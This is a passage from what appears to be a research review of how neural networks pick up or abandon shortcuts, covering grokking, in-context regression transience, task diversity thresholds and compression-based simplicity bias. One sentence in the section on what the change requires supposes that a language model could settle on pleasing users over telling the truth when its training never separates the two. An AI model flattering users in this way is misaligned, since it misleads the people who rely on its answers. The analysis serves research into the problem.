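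### Learning the exceptions to a shortcut

In grokking, memorization takes the place of a shortcut. Chou and Hoang (2026) studied a true shortcut in *When Data Imbalance Helps*. They trained transformers to classify the sum of five whole numbers between 0 and 19 as odd or even. In most of the 16,384 training examples, the largest number and the sum were either both odd or both even, so a network could do well by using only the largest number.

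They trained 30 networks of each design, from different random starting points, for up to 15,000 epochs. The designs differ in the number of layers and attention heads (separate copies of the attention operation). The test was 2,048 new lists on which the shortcut always gave the wrong answer. The table shows how many of each design's 30 networks got the whole test right at some point in training.

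| Network | Shortcut right in 50% of training examples | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| One layer, two heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two layers, one head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

When the shortcut was right 90% of the time, all four designs quickly reached almost perfect accuracy on examples that fit the shortcut, while their accuracy on the exceptions fell to nearly zero. Almost all the one-layer networks stayed that way. In the two-layer networks that recovered, accuracy on the exceptions began to rise anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 epochs into training, while accuracy on the other examples stayed close to perfect. Stopping all the runs at epoch 200 would have made every design appear to fail.

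Surprisingly, the two-layer networks in the table did better when the shortcut was more reliable. Chou and Hoang suggest that a network with a strong shortcut soon fits the ordinary examples, which then have little effect on training and leave the exceptions to dominate it. But the exceptions don't dominate when the network gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.9. The network is then off by 0.1 on each ordinary example and by 0.9 on each exception, so each exception pulls nine times as hard. Since there are nine times as many ordinary examples, the two pulls cancel. The stuck networks with one layer and one head were close to this balance, with each exception pulling about 8.8 times as hard as an ordinary example, in almost exactly the opposite direction.

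A strong pull from the exceptions is therefore not enough, because the network also needs a way to get better at them without getting worse at everything else. A second layer may provide this. Chou and Hoang suggest something similar about capacity, but say their evidence is correlational.

The shortcut may also have helped because both it and the true rule require the network to identify odd numbers. In the two-layer, two-head networks that recovered, a measure of how well attention heads encoded odd and even had already reached 0.80, out of a possible 0.87, when the shortcut was at its strongest. In networks of the same design trained with an uninformative shortcut, the measure was only about 0.29. If this is the reason, a shortcut unrelated to the true rule, such as the colour of a handwritten digit, would not help in this way.

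Deeper networks did not do better on every task. In one variant, the networks had to give the remainder when the sum was divided by three, and the shortcut was to give the remainder of the largest number instead. The best one-layer design solved this in 15 of 30 runs, and the best two-layer design in 8.

The counts also include networks that later lost the general rule. When Chou and Hoang raised weight decay from 0.1 to 0.4, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks solved the exceptions at some point, but 15 of those then fell back almost to the shortcut. The cause is probably different from that of the similar transience in the regression experiments. There the specialised solution had the lower training loss, whereas a network that returns to this shortcut gets a tenth of its training examples wrong again. Instability under strong weight decay is a likelier explanation.

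### Weight decay and coloured borders

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose that weight decay explains both grokking and the abandonment of shortcuts. They assume that the shortcut and the general solution both fit the training data, but that the shortcut needs larger parameters. Once a network has settled on the shortcut, the loss barely changes and weight decay is the main force acting on it. Each step then shrinks the sum of the squared parameters, which they call the norm, by about the same small fraction. The time needed to leave the shortcut is therefore proportional to

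$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{V_{\text{shortcut}}}{V_{\text{general}}}$$

where each $V$ is the norm of a solution and $\gamma$ is the rate of shrinkage. Doubling the rate should halve the wait.

They predict three outcomes, depending on the strength of weight decay. With weak weight decay, the network relies on the shortcut throughout training. With intermediate weight decay, it switches to the general solution after a delay, and with strong weight decay, it never learns the task properly.

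Their main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They put a coloured border around each training image, with a different colour for each class. In some runs the border always had the right colour for the class, and in others it was wrong for a set share of the images. They then measured "clean accuracy", the accuracy on photographs without borders.

With weight decay held at 0.1, clean accuracy after 200 epochs was 78.2% when the border colour was right half the time. It fell to 74.8% when the colour was right 80% of the time and to 58.5% at 95%. When the colour was always right, clean accuracy was 10.2%, about the same as guessing.

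The evidence for the three regimes is more mixed. This table gives clean accuracy at the end of training when the border colour indicated the correct class for 95% of the images. ResNet18 is a standard image network with about 11 million parameters, and batch normalization is a common way to rescale signals inside a network.

| Network | Weak weight decay | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
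| Small network, 288,000 parameters | 58–69% | 55–58% | 26–44% |
| ResNet18 without normalization | 60.0% | 69.8% | 49.5% |
| ResNet18 with batch normalization | 73.9% | 78.1% | 74.7% |

Both versions of ResNet18 did best with an intermediate amount of weight decay, as predicted. But the small network did at least as well with weak weight decay, which should have left it relying on the shortcut. These accuracies are also from the end of training, so they can't show whether a network first relied on the border and later stopped.

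Truong and Truong conclude that shrinking the parameters is necessary for a better solution but not sufficient. A ResNet18 with group normalization lost about as much of its parameter norm as the one with batch normalization (67% against 66%), but reached a clean accuracy of only 50.5%.

The delay prediction also failed on CIFAR-10, although Truong and Truong report that it held closely for modular addition. On Waterbirds, where the background predicts the type of bird for 95% of training images, accuracy on the hardest group stayed between 7% and 9% regardless of weight decay. They attribute this to the two solutions not differing clearly in norm.

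A deeper problem is that the theory needs the shortcut to have the larger norm, but Truong and Truong also say that networks find the shortcut first because its norm is smaller. The theory also assumes that the shortcut fits the training data. Border colour alone does so only when it is always right, and in that one case the networks learned nothing else. When it is right 95% of the time, a network that follows it has to memorize the exceptions or get them wrong. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore better evidence that exceptions matter than that the norm does.

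### What the change requires

In both studies, networks moved beyond a shortcut only when the training data contained exceptions to it, the network could represent a rule that covers those exceptions, regularization was in a suitable range, and training went on long enough.

The training needed can be very long. The networks trained on lists of numbers processed about 246 million examples, counting repeats of only 16,384 different ones, and 7 of the 30 networks with two layers and two heads still hadn't solved the exceptions. Nobody knows whether more training would have helped them. The result also doesn't show how long the change would take with fresh data, which is closer to how developers pretrain language models.

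The role of weight decay is clearest when the shortcut fits the training data perfectly, as in grokking, because then nothing else favours the general solution. When the shortcut gets some training examples wrong, the loss itself favours a better rule, and weight decay matters less or can even do harm. Other settings matter too. In the coloured-digit experiments by Li and colleagues, networks relied less on colour when each update used fewer examples, and more when the researchers added random noise to the images. They argue that updates computed from the whole dataset favour shortcuts. But small batches aren't always necessary, since Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set in every update and their networks still found the general method.

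The hardest condition to do without is that the training data include cases where the shortcut fails. Longer training may well correct a shortcut that sometimes fails in training, and in one reinforcement learning experiment an agent in a small grid switched from heading for a corner to heading for its real goal. But if a language model's training never included a case in which pleasing the user and telling the truth called for different answers, both dispositions would have the same loss on those examples, so that loss would not favor honesty however long the training lasted.

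## The view that data diversity, not duration, decides

In the experiments so far, the number of tasks in the training data, or how often a shortcut failed, affected the outcome at least as much as the length of training did. According to the third view, the diversity of the data is the main factor. If the data is varied enough, the general solution should last longer than any practical training run, and extra training should not harm it. The best evidence for this view comes from in-context linear regression, because researchers can increase the number of training tasks and leave everything else unchanged.

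### A threshold in the number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on lists of up to about a million tasks. Their standard network had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences. When trained on lists of up to 64 tasks, it behaved like dMMSE, the specialised predictor that averages over the listed tasks. With longer lists, it moved towards ridge regression, the general solution, and did much better than dMMSE on new tasks.

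The researchers then gave the networks two or four times as many sequences per step without lengthening the lists. With lists of up to 16,384 tasks, this pushed the networks towards the specialised predictor. But with 32,768 tasks or more, it brought their predictions closer to ridge regression, on both listed and new tasks. So the number of tasks determined whether longer training helped or harmed generalization. Doubling the number of training steps instead gave the same threshold.

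Raventós and colleagues tested whether networks above the threshold would specialise if they trained for longer. They trained a smaller network, with a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, for two million steps, four times its usual run, and the threshold did not move. On lists of up to 1,024 tasks, the step at which this network came closest to ridge regression grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks, so doubling the list delayed it by about 39%. If that trend continued, the network would reach this point less than twice as late on a list of 4,096 tasks as on a list of 1,024. But on lists longer than 1,024, it was still approaching ridge regression when training ended. The researchers take this break in the trend as a sign that training works differently above the threshold. They caution that their learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, fell during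 the second half of every run, so the last steps changed the networks very little.

The networks above the threshold also seem to have found the same solution as a network that never sees a task twice. The researchers found no large rise in training loss along a straight line between the two sets of parameters, but they did find one when the first network had been trained on fewer than 8,192 tasks.

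One possible explanation is that a network with too many tasks to store stores them only approximately. Raventós and colleagues tested this with a version of dMMSE that spreads each training task over a small range of similar tasks, choosing the amount of spread that worked best on new tasks. The transformers still did better on new tasks than this predictor.

The number of tasks needed was modest, at roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 for inputs of 8, 16 and 32 numbers. It grew about in proportion to input length, whereas the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. dMMSE itself could handle new tasks only if its list of tasks covered much of that space.

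The threshold also depends on the network and its training, so no particular number of tasks is safe in general. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, though the networks then made larger errors. Making the small network wider or deeper raised it. Carroll and colleagues found that 362 tasks were enough with a different network and less noise. Their criterion also differed, because they asked which predictor the finished network resembled, not which way more data would move it.

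### The output as a mix of two predictors

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* explains both the threshold and transience with one formula. It treats the network's output as a weighted average of two predictors:

$$h = p\,h_{\text{mem}} + (1-p)\,h_{\text{gen}}$$

Here $h_{\text{mem}}$ is the memorizing predictor, which uses the list of training tasks, and $h_{\text{gen}}$ is the generalizing predictor, which uses only the wider distribution the tasks came from. In regression, these are dMMSE and ridge regression, respectively. The weight $p$ is the probability an idealised learner would assign to the memorizing predictor after a given amount of training. The model needs two assumptions to predict how $p$ changes.

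The first concerns the speed of learning. The loss of a neural network usually falls as a power law,

$$L(N) \approx L(\infty) + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training steps and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Each step therefore teaches the network less than the one before. Adding up the contributions of $N$ steps gives a total that grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$, and the model uses this total as the amount of evidence that the network has absorbed. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, four times as many steps provide only twice as much evidence.

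The second assumption is a preference for simple predictors. Before training, a predictor whose shortest description takes $K$ bits gets a probability proportional to $2^{-K^{\beta}}$, where $\beta$ sets how heavily the network penalizes complexity. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest description exactly, so the researchers estimated it by compressing each predictor's code and data with four standard programs and taking the smallest result. The memorizing predictor's description includes its list of tasks, so it grows with the list, while the generalizing predictor's description stays the same length.

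Putting these together gives the log-odds in favour of the memorizing predictor:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta C$$

$\Delta L$ is the loss gap, the amount by which the generalizing predictor does worse on the training tasks. $\Delta C$ is the complexity gap, which is $(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta})\log 2$, and $\gamma$ is a constant that converts training steps into evidence. Like the free energy comparison that Carroll and colleagues use, the formula combines a reward for fit that grows during training with a penalty for complexity. But here the reward grows more slowly than the amount of data, and the penalty does not grow.

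### How long the general solution lasts

The two predictors have equal weight when the log-odds are zero. Solving for $N$ gives the time to transience:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so doubling the complexity gap or halving the loss gap quadruples $N^*$. A longer list both widens the complexity gap and narrows the loss gap, so the general solution's lifetime can grow much faster than the list.

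For illustration, if $\gamma = 1$ and the loss gap is 0.01, a complexity gap of 5 gives $N^* = (5/0.01)^2 = 250{,}000$ steps, and a complexity gap of 10 gives a million. If the loss gap also falls to 0.005, $N^*$ rises to four million. The table shows the weight on the memorizing predictor during training, with the loss gap kept at 0.01.

| Training steps | Complexity gap of 5 | Complexity gap of 10 |
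|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 5% | Less than 0.1% |
| 160,000 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 250,000 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 360,000 | 73% | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 50% |

With the larger gap, a researcher who stopped at 360,000 steps would see a network that generalizes and shows almost no sign of change. On this account, the threshold is the list length at which $N^*$ exceeds the length of the experiment.

The gradual shift in the table also resembles what real networks do. In the free energy formula, every sample counts as a full unit of evidence, so an ideal learner switches from one predictor to the other almost at once. In the table, evidence builds up slowly enough that the network spends a long time between the two.

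The gap $\Delta C$ already includes the exponent $\beta$, so doubling the number of bits in the list does not necessarily double the gap. If $\beta$ were 0.5 and the list made up most of the description, doubling the bits would widen the gap by about 41% and, with $\alpha$ at 0.5, roughly double $N^*$.

### How well the formula fits

The researchers tested the model on regression, on classification and on a simpler problem about urns. In the urn problem, each task is an urn with its own mixture of ball types, and the network predicts the next ball from a series of draws. The memorizing predictor estimates which training urn the balls probably came from. The generalizing predictor counts how often each type has appeared and adds one to every count.

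They fitted only three numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to each set of 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks. They used 80% of the combinations of task number and training time for each fit and tested it on the rest. Over 72 such sets, the model predicted the networks' outputs closely. In regression, the mean $R^2$, the share of variation in the outputs that the model accounts for, was 0.97. An earlier method by Park and colleagues also described a network as a mix of predictors, but it needed a separate weight for every combination, often more than 900.

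A high $R^2$ is weaker evidence than it seems, because both predictors are good at regression and often agree, so almost any mix of them would be roughly right. Stronger evidence is that the predicted weight $p$ had a correlation of 0.99 with a separate measure of how close the regression networks were to each predictor, which the researchers did not use to fit the model. Without $\alpha$, the model memorized far too quickly, and without $\beta$, it penalized complexity far too heavily.

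The fit leaves out the start of training, when the network resembles neither predictor, and covers only sequences built from the training tasks. In three of the classification settings, the compression programs reduced both predictors' code to about the same size, although memorizing a few items was clearly easier for the networks. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five. File size is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a predictor is for a transformer to learn.

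The researchers also varied the width of the feed-forward layers, which process each position in a sequence separately, from 32 to 512 units. Wider networks specialised more readily, and the fitted value of $\beta$ fell steeply with width. This agrees with the higher threshold that Raventós and colleagues found when they enlarged their small network. It seems to conflict with Singh and colleagues' experiments on handwritten characters, in which wider networks lost in-context learning more slowly, but the difference in tasks may explain this. If the newer result holds for larger models, a dataset diverse enough for a small model may not be diverse enough for a bigger one.

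### Does transience ever stop?

The formula supports the diversity view for any practical length of training, but it does not make the general solution permanent. Every finite list leaves some loss gap, so $N^*$ is also finite, however large. In the urn problem, the researchers trained networks with up to 128 urns for 100,000 steps. To look for late transience, they trained a network with 256 urns for two million steps and one with 512 urns for ten million. The time to transience rose faster than the number of urns, as predicted. In the last two cases where they observed transience, it came even later than predicted.

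*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* also disputes the claim by Raventós and colleagues that networks above the threshold only get closer to the general solution. It reports that regression networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks generalized throughout 100,000 training steps, but that their predictions were approaching both the general predictor and the memorizing one, and approaching the memorizing one faster.

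An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the general and specialised predictors are 0.10 apart. A network is at first 0.05 from the general predictor and 0.12 from the specialised one, and later 0.04 and 0.09. The network is now closer to ridge regression, the general predictor, which is what Raventós and colleagues measured. But on a scale where 0 is the general predictor and 1 is the specialised one, it has moved towards the specialised one, from 0.15 to 0.25.

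The drift is good evidence that a falling distance from ridge regression does not guarantee a permanent general solution, but weaker evidence against the original threshold. Lists of 256 and 512 tasks are well below the threshold in the networks that Raventós and colleagues trained, which needed 32,768 tasks. The relative scale can also exaggerate small changes on long lists, where the two predictors are close together. The researchers think that every network they examined would eventually move away from the general solution, but they infer this from the trend.

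Some of their other results suggest the opposite. With a constant learning rate, several networks stopped partway between the two predictors, although the formula predicts they would continue to the specialised one. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought the networks closer to the predicted path, but not reliably. In regression, it worked when the learning rate first rose to its peak over 500 steps but failed when the rise took 5,000.

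Carroll and colleagues considered four explanations for why their networks with 362 or more tasks never specialised, and left the question open.

- **Limited capacity.** The network may be unable to represent dMMSE accurately enough to beat ridge regression. Smaller networks did have slightly lower thresholds. But 362 tasks amount to only 2,896 numbers, and the main network had 2.65 million parameters, so storage alone seems an unlikely obstacle.
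- **Too little training.** The turn away from ridge regression came later for longer lists, but near the threshold it was still far from the end of the run.
- **Lost flexibility.** The threshold roughly coincided with the list length at which the turn would have run into a late fall in complexity that affected nearly all the networks. In a similar network, many internal weights shrank to almost zero during such a fall, which could make further change difficult.
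- **A difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning.** Real training may not follow the theory that predicts eventual specialisation.

### A race between circuits and a limit on storage

A study of Markov chains suggests that two different thresholds have been mixed up. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed list of ten-state Markov chains. Each chain has a table that gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. The general solution counts which states have followed the current one earlier in the sequence. The specialised solution works out which listed chain produced the sequence and recalls its table. It needs less of the sequence to predict well, but the network has to store every table.

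The first threshold was at about 94 chains. Networks trained on fewer chains began with a crude general method based on how often each state appears, then memorized the chains without ever developing the better general solution. Networks trained on more chains did develop it, though many lost it later. Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to a race between two circuits. The circuit for the general solution takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while the memorizing circuit takes longer when there are more. Whichever gets ahead starts to make most of the predictions, which weakens the training signal to the other. Near the threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting point either developed the better solution or memorized without it, with few in between.

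To test this, the researchers slowed learning in a part of the network that the general solution needs, without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. In another experiment, they made memorizing easier by giving the network each chain's identity, and the threshold rose about tenfold. The first experiment is more useful for comparing theories because it left the list, the loss gap and the length of each predictor's description unchanged, so a theory based only on those quantities would not predict the higher threshold. The second also made the specialised solution simpler, so the loss-complexity tradeoff could explain its result equally well.

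The second threshold concerns whether the general solution survives. For lists between the two thresholds, Gibson and colleagues measured the wait between the appearance of the general solution and the point where the training loss fell below the best that this solution can achieve, which is impossible without memorizing. The wait grew roughly as

$$\frac{1}{(K_2^* - K)^2}$$

where $K$ is the number of chains and $K_2^*$ is about 7,000. By this formula, the wait is four times as long for 4,000 chains as for 1,000, and 36 times as long for 6,000. At 7,000 it becomes infinite. The researchers also measured the share of chains that each network memorized. That share fell as the list grew, and a straight line through the results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains, which is reasonably close to the other estimate.

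They propose that the network has reached a limit on what it can store and retrieve. To find what sets this limit, they built a simplified network that keeps only the circuit behind the specialised solution. One part recognises the chain, and another turns the result into predictions. This network memorised the chains when there were few, but approximated the general solution when there were many and it had enough room for its summary of the sequence. Its limit was the number of chains beyond which memorising no longer beat the general solution. Removing one hidden layer from the prediction part lowered this limit by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the recognition part made almost no difference. So the network can run out of capacity for recall while it can still tell the chains apart. This may also be why wider feed-forward layers make specialisation easier.

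If this is right, a network trained on more than about 7,000 chains would keep the general solution indefinitely, because no specialised solution it can reach has a lower loss. But no finite experiment can confirm this, and both estimates of the limit are extrapolations. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of networks with longer lists was still falling slowly, so some might eventually memorize. A storage limit would also depend on the network rather than the data, so a larger network could begin to specialise on the same list.

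### The shape of the task set

Turnbull and Simon question whether the number of tasks matters in itself. In their account, the general solution is an unfinished version of the specialised one, and a network moves from the first to the second by learning finer and finer statistics of the task list. A short random list is usually off-centre, more spread out in some directions than others, and irregular in its finer details. These irregularities shrink as the list grows, because a larger random sample looks more like the bell curve it was drawn from. More tasks would then help only because they leave the network less irregularity to learn.

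Turnbull and Simon first found the usual effect of diversity in their fixed-feature networks, which have no attention. They used random task lists of different lengths. Such a network followed dMMSE on lists of up to about 4 tasks, then moved closer to ridge regression as the lists grew to about 64.

Turnbull and Simon then chose the tasks by hand instead of drawing them at random. For inputs of three numbers, they picked four tasks at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so that the tasks averaged zero and were spread equally in every direction. A fixed-feature network trained on only these four tasks handled new tasks almost perfectly and had not started to memorize after a billion samples. They still expect it to memorize with unlimited data.

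The experiment shows that a very short list can be enough, but there is another possible explanation. Each sequence contained 96 pairs, far more than needed to estimate three unknown weights, so ridge regression was already nearly perfect on the four training tasks. The specialised solution could therefore reduce the loss only slightly, and a small loss gap also predicts a long delay.

Turnbull and Simon's transformer experiment is harder to explain away. Reducing the kurtosis of a 256-task list delayed or prevented specialisation, with little change in the loss gap. The two lists with reduced kurtosis were also symmetric, with every task matched by its opposite, so a compression program should need no more space for them than for an ordinary list, and perhaps less. If complexity is measured that way, as in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, the networks should not have taken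 longer to specialise. Turnbull and Simon did not measure the LLC, which also depends on the network and might still be higher for those lists.

The distribution that tasks are drawn from also limits how much diversity can help. In all these experiments, the "new" tasks come from the same bell curve as the listed ones. Carroll and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a network received a new task in every sequence, the most diverse training possible from that source. Late in training, its performance on ordinary tasks stayed about the same, but it got worse at tasks with unusually large weights, which the bell curve almost never produces. So a network can specialize to the source of its tasks even when there is no list to memorize, and more tasks from the same source would not have helped.

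This makes it hard to apply the results to language models. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks or measure their diversity. If Turnbull and Simon are right, even a reliable count of tasks would not be enough, because two collections with the same number of tasks could lead to very different results.

### Predictions that would separate the accounts

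The accounts agree about most of the existing experiments, but they make different predictions for some that researchers could run.

**Very long training near the storage limit.** According to the fit by Gibson and colleagues, a network trained on 6,500 chains should take 16 times as long to memorize them as one trained on 5,000, although it has only 30% more chains. If the time to transience instead followed a power law in the number of tasks, the exponent would have to be above 10 to give the same increase. Beyond 7,000 chains, the storage account predicts that the network never specialises, while the loss-complexity formula predicts that it does so after a finite time. An experiment that found no specialisation would be hard to interpret, because that time could be too long to observe.

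A researcher could let a network memorize 64 regression tasks, then gradually add more until there are 512. If the network's loss stayed below that of ridge regression, it would clearly have enough capacity for the specialised solution. The path that training takes would then explain why networks trained on 512 tasks from the start don't reach that solution. If the network fell back to ridge regression, limited capacity would be a more likely explanation, though the network might also have had trouble learning the added tasks.

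One way to test whether networks stop specialising because they become rigid is to prevent the late collapse of their internal weights. If rigidity is the cause, transience should then continue on lists of 362 tasks or more, whereas a storage limit would still stop it. Raising the learning rate again late in training would be a cruder test, since it could also disturb the general solution directly.

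Turnbull and Simon varied the shape of a task list and kept its length fixed. The reverse experiment would vary the length, using for example lists of 64, 256 and 1,024 tasks with matching statistics and nearly equal loss gaps. If shape decides when networks specialise, networks trained on the three lists should start at about the same time. If it depends instead on how much the network has to store, the one with the longest list should start much later than the others.

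## Is the general solution simpler than the shortcut?

The first two views, that long training ends in specialised solutions and that it replaces shortcuts with general ones, rely on much the same mechanism. A network usually starts with a simple solution and moves to whatever fits the training distribution better. The views differ mainly over which solution is simple. For in-context regression, the simple solution was ridge regression, which is the general one. When the colour of an image's border usually indicates its class, the simple solution is the shortcut of using that colour.

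Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, cover both situations with one formula by treating learning as compression. Suppose someone has to send the labels of $N$ training examples to a colleague who already has the inputs. They can send a rule, then extra bits to make up for its imperfect predictions. Leaving out the noise that no rule can predict, the total length of the message is

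$$L(p) + N\,D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule $p$, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example. The idealised learner picks the rule with the smallest total. As in the free energy formula, simple rules win when data is scarce and accurate ones win when it is plentiful. A complex rule $b$ overtakes a simpler rule $a$ at

$$N^* = \frac{L(b) - L(a)}{D(a) - D(b)}$$

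Suppose a network can classify handwritten digits by their colour, by their shape, or by memorizing watermarks in the images, and only shape is reliable outside the training distribution. Using invented numbers, say the colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 extra bits per example, the shape rule takes 600 bits and needs 0.1, and the watermark rule takes 2,600 bits and needs no extra bits.

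| Training examples | Colour, total bits | Shape, total bits | Watermarks, total bits | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 650 | 2,600 | Colour |
| 5,000 | 2,600 | 1,100 | 2,600 | Shape |
| 50,000 | 25,100 | 5,600 | 2,600 | Watermarks |

The learner switches from colour to shape at 1,250 examples and from shape to watermarks at 20,000, so more data first helps generalization and then harms it. If the shape rule took more than 2,100 bits to describe, it would never give the shortest total description, and the learner would switch directly from colour to watermarks.

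Marty and colleagues tested the idea on images with these three features, training new networks on datasets of different sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured the fall in accuracy. When colour was the simpler but less accurate cue, networks trained on larger datasets relied on shape instead. When the watermarks were complex but more accurate, reliance on shape peaked at a medium dataset size, then gave way to reliance on the watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

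Some of this agreement was to be expected, because "simple" here means "quick for these networks to learn". The researchers estimated the length of a rule by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative and adding up the extra loss before the networks learned it. But they measured each feature separately, and the formula then predicted which one a network would choose when all were available.

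The experiments varied the amount of data, not the length of training, so they bear on longer training only when every example is new.

### Four combinations

The compression formula describes two of the four cases below. "Fits better" means a lower loss on the training distribution.

| Simplicity and fit | What happens | Everyday example | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general solution is simpler, but the specialised one fits better | The general solution comes first, then fades | A baker starts with the times in the recipe, then adapts to the quirks of one oven and burns the bread in another | Regression with 16 to 128 tasks (Carroll and colleagues) |
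| The shortcut is simpler, but the general solution fits better | The shortcut comes first, then gives way | A pupil adds whenever a problem contains the word "altogether", until enough wrong answers force a closer reading | Digits with an unreliable colour (Marty and colleagues) |
| Both fit equally well | The loss cannot choose, so simplicity and the details of optimization do | The front-door key is both the largest on the ring and the only brass one, so either rule finds it | Two grammar rules that agree on every training example |
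| One solution is simpler and also fits better | It wins throughout | A barista with two customers remembers both orders | Regression with up to four tasks (Carroll and colleagues) |

A solution that wins on both counts can also be the general one, as ridge regression is when every sequence has a new task.

The simpler solution doesn't always come first. In grokking, simplicity, at least as weight decay measures it, decides only where the network ends up.

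### Two rules that fit equally well

The choice between equally good rules is easiest to study in grammar. Moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front of a sentence often produces the same question as moving the first auxiliary. But for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", only the main-clause rule produces a grammatical question.

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) trained small transformers on questions for which both rules work, and compared five training objectives. Only language modelling, in which the network predicts every word of the text, consistently led to the grammatical rule across the tasks. Networks trained on other objectives, such as predicting only the finished question, often didn't learn that rule.

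They suggest that the grammatical rule is simpler for a network that has to model whole sentences. "Move the first auxiliary" is a short rule, but a network that handled every dependency between words by word order would need many separate rules, whereas one phrase structure covers them all. To check this on subject-verb agreement, they wrote grammars by hand and scored each for simplicity and fit. To cover 180 sentence types, a phrase-structure grammar needed 38 production rules, and one that worked word by word needed 63. The phrase-structure grammar scored best, and the transformers learned the grammatical rule. For 18 sentence types, the two grammars were nearly the same size (21 and 22 rules). A crude grammar that lets any kind of word follow any other scored best, and the transformers did not learn the grammatical rule.

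The variety of the data can therefore change which solution is simpler, as well as how well each one fits, so the diversity view belongs in the same scheme. Adding sentence types makes the word-by-word grammar grow faster than the phrase-structure grammar, much as adding regression tasks lengthens the list a network has to memorize.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) similarly reports that networks learned the grammatical rule from data with many clauses in the middle of sentences, and the surface rule from data with clauses only at the end. Only the training runs that settled fully on one rule behaved stably on unfamiliar sentences. Networks can also take a long time to settle on a rule, as the late gains in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* showed.

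A network that behaves well on average may still contain the other rule. Ahuja and colleagues removed attention heads from a trained network and found smaller networks inside it that followed each rule. Both persisted throughout training, but the separate networks disappeared when the training data included examples that only the grammatical rule gets right.

### When the shortest rule is the wrong one

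*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a preference for simplicity leads to the wrong answer. The inputs are graphs, meaning sets of points with lines between them, and two of the points are labeled $s$ and $t$. In every positive training example, the graph is a single ring with $s$ and $t$ directly opposite each other. In every negative example, the graph is two separate rings, with $s$ on one and $t$ on the other.

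The intended rule is that $s$ and $t$ must lie on the same ring, exactly halfway round from each other. Checking only whether $s$ and $t$ are connected gives the right answer for every training input, and it doesn't require measuring a distance. But it gives the wrong answer when $s$ and $t$ are neighbours on a ring of eight points, because they are connected but not opposite.

Both rules have zero training loss, so adding more graphs of the same two kinds, even with larger rings, does not make the intended rule fit better than the other. For the intended rule to fit better, the training data would need to include graphs in which $s$ and $t$ are connected but not opposite.

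In another of their examples, more varied data could remove the shortcut. The task is to recognise strings of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Among strings of up to four digits, only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a list of those two may be shorter than the general rule. For strings of up to 100 digits, the list would need 50 entries. If training included longer and longer strings, the general rule would eventually be shorter than the list.

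Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that fits all the training data and is shorter than the intended one. By that definition, a preference for simplicity always favors the shortcut over the general solution. Their definition, like the one Li and colleagues use, leaves out fine adjustments that a network learns late.

They also planted shortcuts in a nested arithmetic task, where networks had to work out expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit, and write down their intermediate steps. In one version, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer during training, so a network could copy it. Across six shortcuts, networks that could see all the earlier steps scored at least 99.7% on the training distribution. When the researchers broke the link between shortcut and answer, accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and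 the networks gave the shortcut's answer in 70% to 99% of cases.

Networks that saw only the current subproblem still scored between 86% and 99.7% on the same tests. Hiding the surrounding text removed the shortcuts, so their simplicity no longer gave them an advantage. This remedy requires knowing which information a correct solution doesn't need.

### A structured part and a shortcut part

In the graph example, a preference for simplicity favours the shortcut. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, analyse what happens if regularization favours the general solution instead. They write a predictor as a sum,

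$$f = g + h$$

where $g$ is a structured part that carries over to new data and $h$ is a shortcut part that does not. Training minimizes the loss of $g + h$ on the training distribution plus a separate penalty on each part.

The result depends on four assumptions:

- The structured part's loss on new data stays within a constant factor of its loss on the training distribution.
- On new data, the shortcut part cannot correct more than a limited share of the errors that the structured part leaves.
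- The shortcut part can have a large effect on the output only if it incurs a large penalty.
- The best structured solution incurs only a small penalty.

Let $\epsilon$ be the lowest training loss that the structured part can reach alone, and let $\rho$ be a limit on the penalty for that solution. Xue and colleagues prove that

$$C_1\,\epsilon \;\le\; \text{OOD loss} \;\le\; C_2\,(\epsilon + \rho)$$

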